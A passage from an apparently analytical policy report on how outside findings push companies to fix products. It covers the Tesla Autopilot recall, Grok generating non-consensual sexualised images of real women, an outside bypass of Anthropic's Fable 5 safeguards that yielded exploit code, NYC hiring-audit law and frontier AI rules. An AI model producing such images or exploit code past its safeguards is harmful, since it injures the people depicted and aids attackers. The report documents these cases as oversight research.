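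| February 2026 | The department confirms that Tesla has stopped using the name |

Tesla left the board's recommendations unanswered for years but filed a recall 57 days after it began meeting with NHTSA. NHTSA's greater power is the obvious explanation, though it also had much more evidence by then. Its investigators had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role.

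The board's contribution to the recall is less clear. It had described the hazard almost four years before NHTSA opened its investigation, and had asked NHTSA to look into it. But when NHTSA opened the investigation in 2021, it cited a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) traces the recall to the agency's own investigation and doesn't mention the board. NHTSA might have acted at about the same time even if the board had never written to anyone.

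### Whether the recall fixed the hazard

The recall was a software update with five parts. It made some warnings larger, checked drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. These changes resemble the board's recommendation about driver attention. The board also recommended limiting where the system could operate. Tesla's filing acknowledged that drivers could use Autopilot off the highway, but the remedy only required more attention from them as they approached traffic lights and stop signs.

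Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The recall was a success by the usual measure, the share of cars updated, but that measure doesn't show whether the software made the cars safer. NHTSA began examining that question less than five months after the recall.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sets out the agency's doubts about the remedy. The agency had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When staff at its test centre covered the camera that watches the driver, they couldn't find any difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. Another part of the remedy, which makes it more obvious that Autopilot has switched off, worked on existing cars only if the owner turned it on in a menu. The driver could turn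 it off again, even while driving. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe much analysis had shown the fixes would improve safety.

The 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed. About two million cars were on the road, and a good remedy would still leave some crashes. The useful comparison is

crashes per mile with the update ÷ crashes per mile without it

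A result well below 1 would suggest that the update helped, provided that the drivers and roads were similar. NHTSA demanded the mileage figures needed for this calculation, week by week, along with counts of warnings and suspended drivers. It also asked why Tesla had released two other safety updates outside the recall, for skidding on wet roads and for collisions in turn lanes. The safety board had no comparable power over Tesla after the investigation ended. An AI evaluator that suspects a silent fix usually has to guess because, unlike a regulator, it cannot demand the records that show when and why the company made the change.

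### A licence and a name

California got a more definite result on the narrower question of whether Tesla had misled buyers about what its cars could do. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused the company of doing so, and an administrative law judge agreed after a five-day hearing in July 2025. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the name Autopilot followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

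The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, it permanently set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to resolve the problem with the name before it would suspend sales. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) put the period at 90 days. Tesla could either stop using the name or confirm that its cars could drive without a human monitoring them.

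Tesla protested that no customer had complained, but it stopped using the name, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* confirmed in February 2026 that there would be no suspension. The evidence that the threat caused the change is about as strong as it can be without an experiment, because the department named the change it wanted, set a deadline and stated the penalty for missing it. The threat was also believable, because the department had suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in 2023, although Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* notes that it rarely takes drastic action against manufacturers.

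Tesla only changed a name, though, while the board had wanted it to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. Under the decision rule, a month without sales in California easily outweighs the cost of a new name. The case doesn't show whether the same threat would have made Tesla restrict Autopilot, because the department never asked for that.

### Grok and the images of January 2026

At the start of 2026, people on the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women in photographs. The images appeared in public replies, so outsiders could find the fault without special access. According to Polskie Radio, the BBC reported seeing altered pictures of women in sexual positions, and one woman told the BBC that users had made more than 100 such images of her without her consent. Governments and regulators reacted within days.

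| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Users and reporters | Show that Grok makes sexualised images of real people |
| Early January | X | Warns that users who prompt Grok for illegal content will face consequences |
| Early January | India | Orders X to stop obscene images and report back within 72 hours |
| 7 January | Australia | Its online safety regulator says it is investigating |
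| About 8 January | European Commission | Orders X to keep all documents about Grok |
| About 9 January | X | Limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocks Grok temporarily |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California | The attorney general opens an investigation of xAI, Grok's developer |
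| 14 January, hours later | xAI and X | Restrict the editing of images of people and block some images by location |

X initially blamed users for the problem and didn't change the tool. It limited free users after India had ordered it to act and Australia had begun investigating, but before any country had blocked Grok, so X took some action without a ban. The step was weak. The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* quotes the British prime minister's office complaining that X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service". The office also said X had shown how quickly it could act when it wanted to.

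The stricter limits followed two national blocks and Ofcom's formal investigation. Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content* stresses that they came only hours after California's announcement. The blocks and Ofcom's investigation are more likely causes than that announcement, because companies rarely design and release a new restriction within hours. DW also reports that the European Commission had acknowledged X's additional measures before X announced them, so X must have started work on at least some of them earlier. Several governments were pressing X at once, though, and nobody can separate their effects.

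The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia probably cost the company little revenue, but they showed that governments were willing to block a service. Ofcom posed a larger threat because, under the Online Safety Act, it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University, told the BBC that Ofcom could seek a block immediately, but only in "rare circumstances", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*.

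The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that xAI blocked some images based on the user's location, limiting the block to places where the images were illegal. Reporters had shown everyone the same fault, but users in countries without such a law got less protection.

When X announced the repair, none of these regulators had confirmed that it worked. Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development" the next day and continued its investigation into what had gone wrong. Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing inquiry, and Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the chatbot from spreading fake sexual content. A company responding only to a journalist's finding could have announced the same measures and waited for reporters to lose interest.

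### The order against Anthropic's models

The US government moved fastest of all in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. An outside finding played a part. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order came after officials learned of the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5's safeguards. In one case, the model had produced code showing how to exploit a software flaw it had found.

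According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release. At least five other companies also called that night or the next morning. One official said that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes to take the models down, and wouldn't explain the threat. The written order arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

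Amazon was an unusual inspector because it had invested in Anthropic and sold access to its models. It also may not have started the inquiry. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make Amazon more like a consultant than a whistleblower.

The order may also have had reasons other than the Amazon report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the same bypass. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said that nobody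 from the White House had raised the subject. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad, because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it. If relations had been better, officials might have given the company more time.

Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its newest public model over a finding it considered minor. It reported that every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and saw the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

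The order still led to a fix. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, by its own measurement. It also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The link between the finding and the change is clear, because Anthropic named the finding and built the filter to address it. It is less clear whether users benefited, because the filter more often blocks harmless requests from people writing and debugging software. Anthropic regarded the original behaviour as routine defensive work, and probably wouldn't have accepted the extra blocking without the order.

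A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when officials first raised it. That claim suits the government, but its logic is sound. Under the decision rule, Anthropic seems to have set p too low. It had told officials about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, so it had little reason to expect them to stop the model three days later.

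### Terms for lifting the order

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to be released to a list of approved organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

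Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The testers will be in a stronger position than before June, even if their formal powers haven't changed, because Anthropic now knows that the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is willing to restrict a model over a finding. The effect may reach other companies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. One person told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

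Its legal basis is doubtful, however. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other experts pointed out that customers use AI models over the internet, and that export rules don't generally cover remote access. Anthropic complied instead of testing the point in court, but a company with less to lose from a long fight might not comply.

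Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The June order lacked an agreed way to decide whether a bypass was serious enough to justify stopping a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four things:

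- how much it lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these. Inspectors could use such a scale to show that a finding deserves an urgent response, and developers to show that one doesn't. But the developers are writing the scale, so governments would need to check that it doesn't understate faults in the developers' own models.

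### New York City's audit law

A legislature could try to avoid such improvised decisions by making inspections compulsory. New York City did this for hiring software, and its experience shows that an audit requirement can achieve little when nobody enforces it and employers don't have to act on the results.

Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion and largely decides the outcome. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. For tools that select or reject people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

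impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. US employment agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit summaries from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, so at most 5% of the employers had visibly done what the law intended.

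The other employers may have been complying with the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that a human made the real decision, in which case the law wouldn't cover their software. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

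Posting a bad result can also hurt an employer, because a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim. An employer that posts nothing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $546,500. That would matter to most employers if they expected the city to notice.

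Companies had little reason to expect New York City to enforce its law requiring audits of hiring software. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible department relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. Job candidates are unlikely to complain about a missing audit if they don't know that software rejected them. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

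Better enforcement would probably have led to more audits, but it wouldn't have made the tools fairer directly, because the law only requires employers to publish the audit result. Pressure to improve that result would still have had to come from candidates, reporters and courts.

### The rules in December 2026

Some newer rules cover frontier developers. They differ in who learns of a fault and what that party can do about it. The table includes two California bills that were not in force.

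| Rule | Status | Who receives a finding | Must the developer reply or fix? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with powers to penalize developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission, including through alerts from a panel of independent scientists | Must answer the Commission, which can require a fix | The Commission, within the EU |
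| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, from developers or the public | Must report serious incidents, but needn't answer an outsider | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state, from developers | Must report serious incidents within 72 hours | Nobody under this law |
| California SB 813 | Not in force | Private bodies that the state would approve to certify developers | Only to earn or keep certification | Nobody, though a certifier could withdraw its approval |
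| California AB 1405 | Not in force | The auditor's client, with complaints about auditors going to the state | No | Nobody |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor that each signatory has agreed to hire by 31 December | No legal duty | Nobody |
| US export controls | In force, but experts dispute whether they cover remote access | The Commerce Department, by any route | Terms set case by case | The Commerce Department, by restricting foreign access |

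Of the laws in the table, only the EU's connects an outside finding to an explicit power to withdraw a general-purpose model. Independent scientists can warn the Commission about a model, and the Commission can test it or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

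California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay cost the developer $300 million, so even a guaranteed $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision. SB 53 can do more about disclosure, which costs developers little. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. They may weaken the framework, even by dropping a promise like Anthropic's pledge to pause, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

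One California bill, SB 813, would give certified developers a safe harbour. Another, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could make auditors' findings harder for developers to dismiss, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to hire an auditor.

None of these rules gives an inspector such as METR or SecureBio the right to a public answer from the developer. In the EU, the developer answers to the Commission, which may keep the exchange confidential. In California, a member of the public can report a serious incident to the state but can't require the company to respond. Frontier developers have no equivalent of the US Transportation Secretary's duty to answer the safety board.
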